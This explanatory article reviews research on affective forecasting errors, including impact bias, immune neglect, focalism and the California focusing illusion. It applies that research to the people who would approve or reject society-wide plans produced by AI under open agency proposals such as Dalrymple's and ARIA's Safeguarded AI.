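# Affective forecasting errors as evidence on judging unfamiliar outcomes

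## What an affective forecast is and what reviewers of AI plans must predict

Affective forecasting is the prediction of future feelings, either one's own or someone else's. (Psychologists use "affect" to mean feelings and moods.) Someone who turns down a job in a northern city because she expects the winters to make her miserable has made an affective forecast. So has a voter who backs a new tram line because he expects it to make the commute more pleasant. Psychologists and economists at first recorded mostly what people expected to feel. Later they also recorded what people then felt, and the two often differ.

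The difference matters whenever a decision depends on an imagined future. For example, some proposals in artificial intelligence research would have AI systems draw up plans for whole societies and have people accept or refuse them. Those people would have to judge a way of life that nobody has yet tried.

### The parts of a forecast

Wilson and Gilbert are psychologists who did much of the early work on affective forecasting. Their review *Affective Forecasting* (2003) splits a forecast into four parts: the valence of the feeling (pleasant or unpleasant), the specific emotion, its intensity and its duration.

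People usually predict valence correctly, meaning whether an event will feel good or bad. In one experiment, college students competed for a hypothetical date, and chance decided who won. Other students only imagined winning or losing. All of these forecasters expected to be in a better mood after a win than after a loss, and the winners were indeed happier on average. But the forecasters overestimated both how good winning would feel and how bad losing would feel. To see whether the error extended beyond mood ratings, the experimenters also offered what they described as a mood-enhancing herbal drug. Students who imagined losing chose a higher dose than students who had actually lost.

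The Happier Lives Institute, in *Affective forecasting* (2022), concluded that people make no notable errors in predicting valence, which is whether an experience will feel good or bad. Wilson and Gilbert had been more careful. They thought people predicted valence well especially where they had some experience, and acknowledged that a first roller coaster ride may horrify someone who expected a thrill. Someone judging an unfamiliar society also lacks experience of it, so that exception deserves more weight here than the general finding.

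Specific emotions are harder to predict when the situation involves other people. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which Woodzicka and LaFrance told women about a job interview with three sexually harassing questions. The women expected to feel mainly anger. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions, and 28 percent said they would confront the interviewer or leave. Other women then went through such an interview, believing it was real. They felt mainly fear, all of them answered every question, and nobody confronted the interviewer or left. The forecasters had pictured an interview in which protest was easy. Wilson and Gilbert call this misconstrual. The forecaster imagines the wrong event and may then be wrong about every part of the feeling, because the imagined event can differ from the real one to any degree. Misconstrual can make a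 forecast too positive or too negative.

A feeling rises after an event, peaks and falls back towards its usual level. A forecaster can misjudge the speed of the rise, the height of the peak or the speed of the fall, and a single later measurement cannot distinguish these errors of intensity and duration. If a woman expects to be very happy a month after a promotion but is only fairly happy, her joy may never have been as strong as she expected, or it may have reached that strength and faded early.

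Wilson and Gilbert replaced their earlier term "durability bias" with a broader one, "impact bias", which is the tendency to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect feelings. They called it the most prevalent error in research on affective forecasting and listed examples involving romantic breakups, insults, election defeats, parachute jumps and HIV tests. The size of the error is disputed. Levine, Lench and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when people later reported their feelings about the event itself, or reported them immediately after it.

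One reason feelings fade sooner than expected is adaptation, the weakening of an emotional reaction as a person gets used to changed circumstances. Wilson and Gilbert's 2005 article, also titled *Affective Forecasting*, describes a sequence of attention, reaction, explanation and adaptation. A student who gets an unexpected A can think of little else and is overjoyed. She then looks for reasons, and once she finds some, the grade starts to seem inevitable. After that she thinks about it less often and reacts less strongly when she does.

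An experiment with dollar coins supports the third step. Researchers handed students in a library a card with a coin attached. Five minutes later, the students were in a better mood if the text on the card made the gift hard to explain, although forecasters had predicted the reverse. Explanation is probably only part of why emotions fade, since Wilson and Gilbert (2008) also describe bodily processes that dampen strong arousal without any reasoning.

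### Forecast minus report

Researchers measure error by subtraction. A person forecasts a feeling on a scale, later reports the feeling on the same scale, and the error is the forecast minus the report. Suppose that Anna and Ben each forecast how pleasant three weekends will be, from 0 to 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| Weekend | Anna's forecast | Anna's report | Error | Ben's forecast | Ben's report | Error |
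|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting friends | 80 | 65 | +15 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Hiking | 60 | 50 | +10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Painting the kitchen | 40 | 35 | +5 | 60 | 40 | +20 |

Anna's forecasts are too optimistic by 10 points on average, but they rank the weekends correctly. That makes them more useful for choosing a weekend than Ben's, which rank the weekends in reverse order even though his errors average zero.

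*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two qualities. Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted level of feeling is to the reported level. Relative accuracy is how well higher forecasts go with higher reports, regardless of the gap between their levels, and researchers express it as a correlation or a regression slope. Anna's correlation is +1 and Ben's is −1.

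Mathieu and Gosling reanalyzed the raw data from 11 earlier articles, covering 16 studies and 1,074 participants, and found that people appeared to be better forecasters on the relative measure than on the absolute one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic. Its clients may generally overestimate how upset a positive test will leave them, but if the clients who expect to be most upset are also the ones who become most upset, staff can tell whom to prepare.

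That is a comparison between people, which suits a clinic that wants to know which client will suffer most from one event. Someone who ranks plans must predict which of several futures will be best for the same population, and skill at the first task does not guarantee skill at the second. Moeck and colleagues tested something closer to the second task by asking whether a person who forecasts a better-than-usual day tends to have one, but predicting ordinary days is still very different from choosing between societies.

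A study's design limits which measures of accuracy can be calculated. In the dating game study, one group forecast and another experienced the result, so the experimenters could compare only group averages. Measuring relative accuracy between people requires a forecast and a report from the same person about the same event.

### Three things a forecast can be compared with

People can report how they feel now, how they felt over a past period, or how they feel about their life as a whole. A forecast may match one of these reports but not another.

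Moeck and colleagues had 209 adults rate their feelings on their phones up to nine times a day for a week. Each evening the participants also rated the day as a whole and forecast their feelings for the next day. On a scale from 0 to 100, forecasts of negative feeling averaged 29.5. The evening ratings also averaged 29.5, so the forecasts had almost no average error compared with them. The ratings made during the day averaged 23.7, so compared with those the forecasts were almost six points too high. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and evening ratings agree because both draw on memory, which is biased.

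*What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) reports a similar result for 41 students on vacation, most of them going somewhere they had never visited. The students predicted their feelings two weeks ahead, reported them during the trip when a pocket computer beeped seven times a day, and recalled them afterwards. They predicted and remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant feeling than they reported during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people leave out the neutral stretches between notable moments.

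About five weeks after the break, the students said whether they would take the same vacation again. Their memories of the trip predicted their answers, and once the analysis accounted for those memories, neither their forecasts nor their feelings during the trip improved the prediction. The sample is small, and the students only stated a wish, without booking a second trip. If the result holds more widely, a population could endorse its society based on memories that differ from what people felt from day to day.

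Memory distorts experience in known ways. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) cite research in which patients' memories of a colonoscopy depended heavily on the worst and final moments and little on how long the procedure lasted.

Life satisfaction differs from feelings because it is a judgement. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, defines "life evaluation" as a person's reflective assessment of life or some part of it, and "affect" as feelings or emotional states, usually at a particular time. Its third component, eudaimonia, covers the sense that one's activities are worthwhile and that one is competent, autonomous and growing. A man who moves to a richer town might correctly predict that his evenings will feel much as before but wrongly predict how he will rate his life. The question "Will people be happy there?" could refer to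 any of the three.

### What a reviewer has to do

The researcher Eric Drexler's open agency model gives the general form of the task. Drexler contrasted it with the familiar picture of a single AI agent that plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, generative models write a variety of plans on request, separate critics help compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks with budgets and schedules. One large model could fill several of these roles. Because the plans are written down, people can read and reject them.

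David Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), gave people a more definite role. Some AI services help build a formal model of the world, and others help stakeholders state their wishes in its terms. A learning algorithm searches for policies that serve those wishes. A "bargaining solver" estimates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks one for which no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. The stakeholders then receive one report on the proposed policy and another on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy by a weighted majority vote or by some rule that a weighted majority prefers.

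People also react to imagined futures earlier in this process. Some of the services that collect wishes would construct futures that meet every stated wish but that people would strongly disapprove of, presumably to show what the wishes had left out. This disapproval can easily rest on an affective forecast.

Dalrymple had little faith in such reactions. He called people's informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent" because they differ between people, within one person, and between descriptions that ought to be equivalent. He preferred a formal property, Q, that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to maintain their previous standard of living. A reviewer can check for such a minimum without knowing how life above it would feel. But people still have to decide what goes into Q, and Dalrymple acknowledged,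 in an objection he raised himself, that confidence in a formal specification has to come from some informal process.

Safeguarded AI, the programme that grew out of these ideas, has since changed course. ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research, launched it with Dalrymple as director. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme sought agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verifiable check between an AI system and its use in the world. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had dropped a planned round of funding for a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models had improved faster than he expected. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely".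 The programme now builds tools for mathematical verification and applies them first to cybersecurity. It ends in late 2027. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

As in the older plan, Ammann wants methods for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and ways to combine their preferences when those are only partly known. The vote on a society-wide policy is still only a proposal.

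A reviewer is a person who approves, rejects or ranks plans that an AI has produced, and an AI-planned world is the arrangement of society that such a plan describes. When a reviewer forecasts life under both the plan and the status quo, the error that matters is the error in the first forecast minus the error in the second. Being familiar with only one of the two can therefore lead to a worse choice than being wrong about both. Suppose life would average 60 on the scale under the plan and 55 without it. A reviewer who rates both ten points too low still chooses correctly, but one who rates the status quo accurately, because she lives in something close to it, and puts the unfamiliar plan at 45 will reject the better future.

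Most participants in forecasting studies predict their own feelings, while a reviewer of AI plans predicts the feelings of millions of other people, some of them not yet born, whose tastes and circumstances she may not share. The Happier Lives Institute has a related worry that people who set global priorities may overlook a problem because their intuitions about happiness are wrong.

Reviewers of AI plans must also predict over a longer time span. The examples in Wilson and Gilbert's 2005 article run from a few minutes to five years. Dalrymple suggested that a top-level policy might run for some number of decades, and on the day of the vote there is no later report of people's feelings to compare with the forecast. Distance in time also seems to change the forecast itself. When Liberman, Sagristano and Trope asked people to imagine a good day, a good day tomorrow included some irritations,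 such as a chemistry test, while a good day a year from now was uniformly pleasant. If a year is enough to remove such irritations, people who read a description of life in forty years may imagine very little of ordinary life.

Reviewers may also care about more than feelings, and whether feelings are the right standard is contested. The OECD treats subjective well-being as one component of well-being, alongside income, health, knowledge, safety, the environment and social connections. A reviewer might refuse a pleasant world because its inhabitants have no say in how it is run, and findings about forecasting errors don't count against that reason. But if she refuses because she expects people without a vote to be miserable, she is making an affective forecast, which may be mistaken. Both reasons can lead to the same vote, and one way to tell them apart is to ask whether she would still refuse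 if the inhabitants turned out to be content.

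## Tenure decisions, breakups and elections: overlooked recovery

People get over many bad events sooner than they expect, partly because they come to think differently about them afterwards. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) proposed that people leave this change of mind out of their predictions. They called the omission immune neglect, after the "psychological immune system", their name for the excuses, reinterpretations and other defences that make bad news bearable. They looked for the error in ordinary life in three studies and tried to isolate its cause in three laboratory experiments.

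### Breakups, tenure and an election

In the first study, 532 students at the University of Texas rated how happy they were "these days" on a scale from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a breakup averaged 5.27 and predicted they would average 3.89 two months after one. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, and the 302 with older breakups averaged 5.46. Forecasts about starting a relationship were much more accurate. Students without a partner predicted they would average 5.79 six months into a relationship, while students in newer relationships averaged 5.91 and those in older ones averaged 5.71.

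Different students made the forecasts and reported on actual breakups, so the gap between the two may have explanations other than forecasting error. Students who take rejection badly may avoid relationships or cling to them, so those who had never had a breakup may have predicted their own reactions correctly. Some of the students who had been through a breakup had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while the forecasters may have imagined being left.

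The second study avoids that last problem, since hardly any assistant professor wants to miss out on tenure, a permanent post. Gilbert and colleagues wrote to current and former assistant professors at the university's liberal arts college. Thirty-three current assistant professors predicted how happy they would be at various times after getting or not getting tenure. Forty-seven people who had got tenure and 20 who had missed out rated their current happiness, again from 1 to 7.

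| Years since decision | Tenure: forecast | Tenure: report | No tenure: forecast | No tenure: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of about two and a half points in the first five years. Among people who had been through the decision, those who got tenure and those who were denied it differed by about half a point. Forecasts for the later years were roughly right.

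However, only seven of the people who reported their happiness had missed tenure in the past five years, too few to tell whether the true difference in happiness was zero or a full point. Only a third of the current assistant professors returned the questionnaire. And those who would be most miserable without tenure may also work hardest to get it, so the people who missed it may have been those who minded least.

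The third study followed the same people over time. During the 1994 election for governor of Texas, 57 voters leaving a campus polling station predicted how happy they would be a month after their candidate won or lost. A month later, the experimenter reached 25 of them by telephone. Supporters of the loser, Ann Richards, had initially rated their happiness at 5.00 on average and expected it to fall to 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, expected 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

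The Richards supporters had also changed their minds about Bush. Before the election they gave him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor, and they expected to give him the same rating a month after a win. They then gave him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office and so had done nothing as governor to earn it. This is the most direct sign of reinterpretation in the three field studies, but it comes from only 15 people. (That is the number in the table of results. The article's text swaps the sizes of the two groups.)

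Across the three studies, people clearly overestimated their unhappiness after bad events (an average effect of about r = 0.4) and barely overestimated their happiness after good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12). Gilbert and colleagues had expected this difference because people defend themselves against bad news and have no reason to do so against good news. They acknowledged that the result was only suggestive. People may see a loss as a bigger event than the matching gain, and would then sensibly expect its effects to last longer. The researchers had also asked forecasters about a named event but asked people who had experienced it only about their happiness in general. According to Levine and colleagues, this change of question inflates the error.

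### How people explain bad news away

Suppose a man applies for a job and doesn't get it. The rejection has to hurt first, because people seldom explain away a setback that doesn't hurt. Then, like the student with the unexpected A, he looks for reasons. He may have been unqualified, the interviewer may have been careless, or the job may have been dull anyway. He more readily notices and remembers whatever supports the less painful explanations, and after a while he believes one of them and feels better.

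How well this works depends on the facts. One careless interviewer is easy to blame, but a panel of careful ones is not.

The man must also not notice that he is inventing an excuse, or it will stop comforting him. When the process succeeds, he remembers only finding out that the interviewer was careless. The next time he predicts how a rejection would feel, he imagines the bad news and the first pang, but he doesn't remember talking himself out of his disappointment last time.

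Trying to imagine the event more vividly may not help. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) mentions an unpublished experiment in which people pretended that a negative personality assessment was about them. Unlike people who believed they had really received such an assessment, they did not dismiss it or disparage its source.

People see this habit of explaining away disappointments in their friends, and most will admit to some of it themselves. Gilbert and colleagues offer three guesses, which they did not test, about why forecasters still leave it out of their predictions. An applicant who decides in advance that a job is nothing special has less to celebrate if she gets it. Thinking about her excuses beforehand might also make them less convincing. If she knew how easily she would get over a failure, she might not work as hard to prevent it.

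People are slow to correct the error through experience. They rarely state a forecast precisely, and they often forget what they expected. Someone who enjoys a roller coaster she had dreaded may decide it was lower than it looked and learn nothing about her own resilience. People also avoid what they dread, so they never find out it would have been bearable. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) add that people may credit God when they are surprised by their own contentment, for example after a transfer to an unattractive town.

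The theory also implies that a small hurt could outlast a large one, if people start explaining a hurt away only once it is bad enough. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of an insult, which seems worse coming from a close friend than from a stranger. But people have more reason to explain away the friend's insult, so they may recover from it sooner.

### The job rejection experiment

An overestimate can have several causes. The forecaster may have imagined the wrong event or forgotten that the rest of life would go on. She may have a false belief about what hurts, exaggerate to motivate herself, or start from how she would feel at first and adjust too little for the passage of time. To distinguish immune neglect from these causes, Gilbert and colleagues staged the same bad event in two versions, one easy to explain away and one hard.

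Ninety-one women at the University of Texas each tried to get a small job that paid $25 for rating products and advertisements. Each woman read her answers to 15 questions into a microphone, believing that business students were listening next door. In the unfair version, one student would make the decision, using questions that had little to do with the job. In the fair version, three students would turn her down only if each independently judged her unfit, and a note with each question explained why it mattered.

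About half of the women then predicted how happy they would be immediately after a rejection and ten minutes later. The rest made no forecast, so the experimenters could check whether forecasting changed the later reports. Every woman then received a letter saying she had not got the job. She rated her happiness on a scale from 1 to 10 immediately, and again after the experimenter had spent ten minutes supposedly making photocopies. The table shows average changes from happiness on arrival for the 78 women whose data the researchers kept.

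| Version and time | Forecast | Report, same women | Report, women who made no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, at once | −2.11 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| Unfair, at once | −2.10 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Fair, ten minutes later | −2.00 | −1.26 | −0.84 |
| Unfair, ten minutes later | −1.90 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The forecasters expected to lose about two points in every case. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected unfairly were back where they had started, while those rejected fairly were still more than a point down.

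The other mistakes do not explain this pattern well. The women knew exactly what they stood to lose, and nothing else important happened in those ten minutes. A false theory, deliberate exaggeration or allowing too little for the passage of time could make every forecast too gloomy, but none of these explains why the women ignored a difference between the two versions that later affected how they felt.

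The evidence for immune neglect is that the forecasts did not differ from each other. That they were generally too low is a separate matter. Forecasts for the moment just after the letter were already about a point and a half too low, and the average error did not grow over the next ten minutes. Unless people find their excuses within seconds, much of that error must have a cause other than immune neglect.

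The evidence for recovery over time is also weaker than summaries usually suggest. Among the women who had made forecasts, those with an unfair rejection gained 0.40 points over the ten minutes, while those with a fair one lost another 0.58, so the gap between them widened mostly because the second group felt worse. Among the women who had made no forecasts, the gap barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.74. The overall test of whether forecasts and reports diverged over time as the theory requires gave p = 0.18, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 18 times in 100. The support comes from comparisons planned in advance, above all the one between fair and unfair rejections after ten minutes (p = 0.018).

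The other two experiments used the same logic. In one, students were told, by either a computer program or two experienced clinicians, that they had the dullest of three personality types. Five minutes later, students with a high opinion of themselves averaged 5.31 out of 7 if the verdict came from the computer and 3.80 if it came from the clinicians. Forecasters with similar self-regard had expected 3.40 for the computer and 4.36 for the clinicians, a difference that could be chance. So people overestimated their distress only when the verdict was easy to dismiss, as immune neglect predicts. However, two of these four averages come from five people each.

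The last experiment used a made-up newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. In one version, the parents and the babysitter had been careful. In the other, the sitter had forgotten to check the lock and watched soap operas for an hour, so readers could blame the sitter and go on believing that such things don't happen to careful people. Forecasters read summaries of both versions and expected their fear and worry to rise by similar amounts on a nine-point scale, 2.42 points for the careful version and 2.21 for the careless one. Among women who read a full story, fear and worry rose by 1.34 points for the careful version and only 0.12 for the careless one.

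These forecasters had seen both summaries, so they probably noticed the difference. But the versions differed in more than blame. The baby in the careless version was severely brain damaged, with two or three years to live, and came from a poorer family in another state. Readers may have been less upset for those reasons.

### Later tests

Immune neglect remains a standard explanation for the impact bias. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, a 2024 article, lists it as one of two main causes, along with focalism, which is thinking too much about the event and too little about everything else. The later studies described here tested immune neglect in new settings and did not rerun the job experiment.

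Hoerger, Quirk and colleagues (2010), in *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, note that researchers have often taken forecasts and reports from different samples because measuring people twice is difficult. Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting distress following romantic breakup*, measured the same students before and after a breakup to test whether people misjudge the initial distress, the speed at which it fades, or both. Live Science's *Breaking Up Not So Hard, Study Finds* reports that, across 26 breakups, the students were less distressed at first than they had predicted and recovered in about ten weeks, half the time they had expected. This supports the 1998 breakup finding without comparing different people. It is weaker support for immune neglect, because milder initial distress takes less time to fade even if the forecaster has judged the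 rate of fading correctly.

Hoerger (2012), in *Coping strategies and immune neglect in affective forecasting*, objected that the earlier evidence was indirect because nobody had measured how participants coped. In January, 325 students predicted how they would feel on Valentine's Day, and on the evening of the holiday they reported how they felt. They also described their day, and eight raters with clinical training used the descriptions to judge how well each student had coped. The 237 students without a date predicted an average of 5.26 on a nine-point scale and reported 6.34. Better coping was correlated with better reported feelings (0.39) but barely with the forecasts (0.08).

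The raters judged coping from descriptions that students wrote on the same evening they reported their moods, so a cheerful student may have described her day more cheerfully. Hoerger replied that the ratings could not simply reflect mood, because forecasts correlated with reported feelings but not with the ratings.

A bigger difficulty is that coping included changing the evening itself. One woman without a date predicted 3.8, went out to dinner with three friends in fancy dresses, and reported 7.8. She had made the evening pleasant, which is different from unconsciously reinterpreting a bad one. Hoerger found that the 88 students who had dates neglected coping too. They expected 8.24 and reported 7.70, and their forecasts took no account of how badly some of them would handle problems on the day. That doesn't fit the original idea of a defence that operates only against bad events. Hoerger's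 results support a broader claim, that people forecast the event and leave out what they will do about it.

### Liking a choice more once it is final

If people come to accept mainly what they cannot change, they should grow to like a final choice more than one they can still reverse. If they also overlook their own coping, they should fail to anticipate this. Gilbert and Ebert tested both predictions at Harvard.

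In one experiment, students learned to take and print black-and-white photographs. Each made two personally meaningful prints and gave one up, supposedly for the project's files in England. Some were told that the print would be sent at once and their choice was final, while others had several days to swap. Students whose choice was final came to prefer their print more strongly than those who could still swap, although only one student wanted to swap. Forecasters had expected the chance to swap to make no difference to how much they liked the print they kept. The difference was still there about a week later, after the option to swap had expired.

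These students had known before choosing whether the choice was final, and those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which students learned this only after choosing. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between the ones they had ranked third and fourth. They then heard either that the choice was final or that they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster an average of 0.7 places higher than before, while students who could exchange it had hardly changed its rank. Forecasters again expected no difference. The two groups who reported their rankings were small, with 14 and 15 students. Twelve of those 29 had chosen the poster they had ranked lower, so the rankings were a rough measure of liking.

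Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster study to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather join. Of these students, 66.3 percent chose the version in which they could change their minds, where participants had ended up less satisfied.

*Reversible decisions* (2013) started from this result and used three further studies to look for the processes behind it. Its subtitle adds "it's also very brown over here" to the saying about greener grass, which matches Gilbert and Ebert's own explanation. A buyer who can still return a small car keeps asking whether it is too small, while one who can't looks for reasons to like it.

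Wanting to keep an option open can still be sensible. Gilbert and Ebert point out that someone who must choose a home, a job or a spouse while knowing little about it may gain a great deal from being able to choose again, and a vote on an untried society would be a choice of that kind. People also adapt only partly to some conditions, and being unable to leave one of those would do much more harm than being unable to exchange a third-choice poster.

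## Football games and life in California: attention to one difference

People have no reason to explain away good news, so immune neglect cannot account for overestimates of how happy it will make them. In 1996, for example, Democrats expected to be much happier in the week after Bill Clinton's re-election, but they were no happier than before. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) cites this result and proposes that people imagine an event without considering what else will be going on in their lives. An assistant professor who pictures getting tenure leaves out the overdue chapter, the dinner guests and the car that needs a new battery.

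Focalism is people's failure to foresee how seldom they will think about an event. It differs from immune neglect, which concerns how they will come to see a bad event. A rejection may hurt just as much whenever someone remembers it, yet do little to spoil a busy week. Because focalism doesn't depend on coping, it should affect forecasts about wins as well as losses.

### An ordinary Monday after the game

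In the first of five experiments, 88 football fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech predicted how happy they would be in the days after a game between the two universities, which was one to two months away. About half of the students first filled in a "diary", which looked like part of a different study. They estimated how much time they would spend on ten activities, such as classes and meals, on the Monday or Tuesday after the game, and then wrote down what they expected to do in each hour of that day. Compared with the other students, they expected the result to affect their happiness less over the following three days, and they expected to think about it less.

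Two years later, 263 fans at the same universities rated their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays over several weeks. On a nine-point scale, Virginia students averaged 0.04 points below their starting level after wins and 0.13 above it after losses. Virginia Tech students averaged 0.15 below after wins and 0.01 below after losses. Some of the fans also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and three of their 283 thoughts mentioned Saturday's game.

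Wilson and colleagues compared forecasts and reports from the same 27 students, all Virginia fans, before and after a 1996 game against North Carolina. The students made their forecasts two months before the game. Virginia won, and the next evening the students reported how happy they were.

| Group | Starting happiness (1 to 9) | Forecast change after a win | Reported change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
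| No diary | 6.71 | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | 7.46 | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The error was about 60 percent smaller in the diary group, but with so few students this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The diary group also started out happier, so it had less room on the scale to predict a rise. The forecasts made without a diary were clearly too high, but it is less certain how much the diary corrected them.

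If focalism is the cause, the diary should work by making students expect to think about the game less. Wilson and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis. They measured how strongly the diary was associated with milder forecasts, before and after accounting for how much each student expected to think about the game. The association weakened significantly in the first experiment (p = 0.03) but not in the small one with 27 students (p = 0.13). Across the four experiments in which they ran the analysis, the combined result was significant (p = 0.002). They acknowledged that such an analysis cannot show which change came first. Students may have lowered their happiness forecasts and then adjusted their estimates of how much they would think about the game.

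A diary could also soften forecasts if students expected the tedium of studying to cancel out the joy of a win. To test this, the researchers asked 73 students to imagine a collision in space that killed several astronauts. One diary listed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and another listed only fairly neutral ones, such as cooking. Both diaries made forecasts milder by about the same amount. Cooking is unlikely to cancel out grief, so the students probably expected it to distract them from the accident.

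The last experiment used good news, an American victory over Iraq and the rescue of hostages at an airport. Students who had first described a typical weekday expected their happiness to rise by an average of 1.08 points over the next few days, while the others expected a rise of 2.16. Because the accident and the victory were both imaginary, these two experiments can show that the exercise makes forecasts milder, but not that it makes them more accurate.

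Another objection is that only the forecasting question named the event, as in the tenure and election studies, so the fans may have been predicting how they would feel while thinking about football. Wilson and colleagues replied that voters had overestimated their reactions to the 1996 election even when the later question included a reminder of it. The researchers also asked 15 students to predict how often they would be in good and bad moods after a game. After a win, the students had fewer good moods and more bad ones than they had predicted.

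The exercise drew on the students' knowledge of their own weekdays. A reviewer can remind herself that people in an AI-planned world will still eat, sleep and catch colds, but she doesn't know what their ordinary weekdays will be like. Wilson and colleagues also suspected that focalism is worse for events further in the future. They cite research in which people allowed for how busy they would be when planning the next week, but much less when planning a week a year away.

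### Later tests of the exercise

In *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, Hoerger, Quirk and colleagues tried a version of the diary before the 2004 presidential election. Half of their 57 students listed their usual weekday activities, and all 57 predicted how they would feel two weeks after the vote. Among supporters of John Kerry, who lost, those who made no list expected their happiness to fall by 2.61 points on a nine-point scale, but it fell by only 0.94. Those who made a list expected a fall of 0.89 points and reported a fall of 0.63.

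Supporters of George W. Bush expected a rise of 0.85 and reported one of 0.60, so they had almost no error to correct, and the list made no significant difference. Focalism should have inflated their forecasts too, but the sample of 20 supporters was too small to rule out a modest effect.

*The Impact Bias in Affective Forecasting* (2015) describes similar tests with people facing admission to graduate study, surgery for a fracture and a move to a new campus. After an exercise that directed attention to other things, forecasts for the first two events no longer differed significantly from later reports, and forecasts for the move became more accurate. (Whether such exercises also help people judge disability is a separate question, which Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, took up.)

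Sevdalis and Harvey (2009), in *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect*, suspect that almost any mental task between thinking of an event and rating the feeling would have the same effect as the diary, because it interferes with the processing behind the rating. They asked 96 students to recall a decision they regretted. Those who rated their regret immediately averaged 4.31 out of 5. The average was 3.69 among students who first listed other events from the time of the decision, and 3.59 among those who first solved simple anagrams unrelated to the decision.

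These were ratings of past decisions, so they don't directly refute an account of forecasts. But the football experiments can't rule out interference, since the students without a diary had no other task before making their forecasts. Hoerger and colleagues found some evidence against interference. If forecasts depend on working memory in the way Sevdalis and Harvey propose, people with more of it should make more extreme forecasts, but Kerry supporters with more working memory did not. The dispute matters for anyone who wants to use the exercise to correct forecasts, because a task that merely interferes would lower every forecast, including those that were already right.

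Focalism may also depend on culture. *Cultural differences in affective forecasting* (Lam, Buehler and colleagues, 2005) found that Canadians of European descent overestimated how happy good events would make them, while East Asians did not. The difference was associated with how narrowly people focused on the event. When the researchers directed attention away from the event, both groups made equally moderate forecasts.

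For the thesis *Cultural differences in holism, focalism and affective forecasting*, Lam (2004) asked people on a cold day how happy they would be when the temperature first reached 20 °C. When it did, a comparable group reported how happy they were. The Canadians of European descent had again overestimated how happy they would be, but the Asian participants had not.

### California and the Midwest

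Many Americans believe that people are happier in California, partly because of its weather. *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) tested this belief with 991 students at the University of Michigan and Ohio State University and 1,002 at the University of California's Los Angeles and Irvine campuses. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives, from −5 to +5. Others estimated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Both groups also rated eleven aspects of life, including job prospects, safety and winter weather.

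The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for differences such as ethnicity.

| Aspect | Students' own lives | Midwesterners rating someone else | Californians rating someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
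| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected a Californian to be more satisfied. The error was modest, around 0.6 points on an eleven-point scale, or about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings. Given the spread of the students' ratings of their own lives, there could be a true difference of about a quarter of a point in either direction, still well below the difference they predicted.

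Students were right that Californians like their climate much better, but they wrongly expected this to make Californians more satisfied with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, meaning that people give too much weight to the part of something they are paying attention to. Each student rated only one person in one place, so the error did not require comparing options side by side, which is a separate problem.

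The students were also wrong about some of the facts. They expected Californians to be much happier with their cultural opportunities, but Californians were not. Schkade and Kahneman think focusing explains this error too, because Los Angeles has more to see than Ann Arbor or Columbus but students rarely go to see it. They have no such explanation for safety. Students expected safety to favor the Midwest, but students rating their own lives were more satisfied with it in California.

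A mediation analysis linked the predicted gap to climate and culture. The region of the imagined student had a strong effect on predicted satisfaction (F = 26.6, where values near 1 indicate no effect). F fell to 0.2 after controlling for expected satisfaction with winter weather, and to 0.1 after controlling for expected satisfaction with cultural opportunities. Controlling for outdoor activities, summer weather or overall climate also made the effect nonsignificant, but controlling for job prospects, finances, safety, social life or academic opportunities did not.

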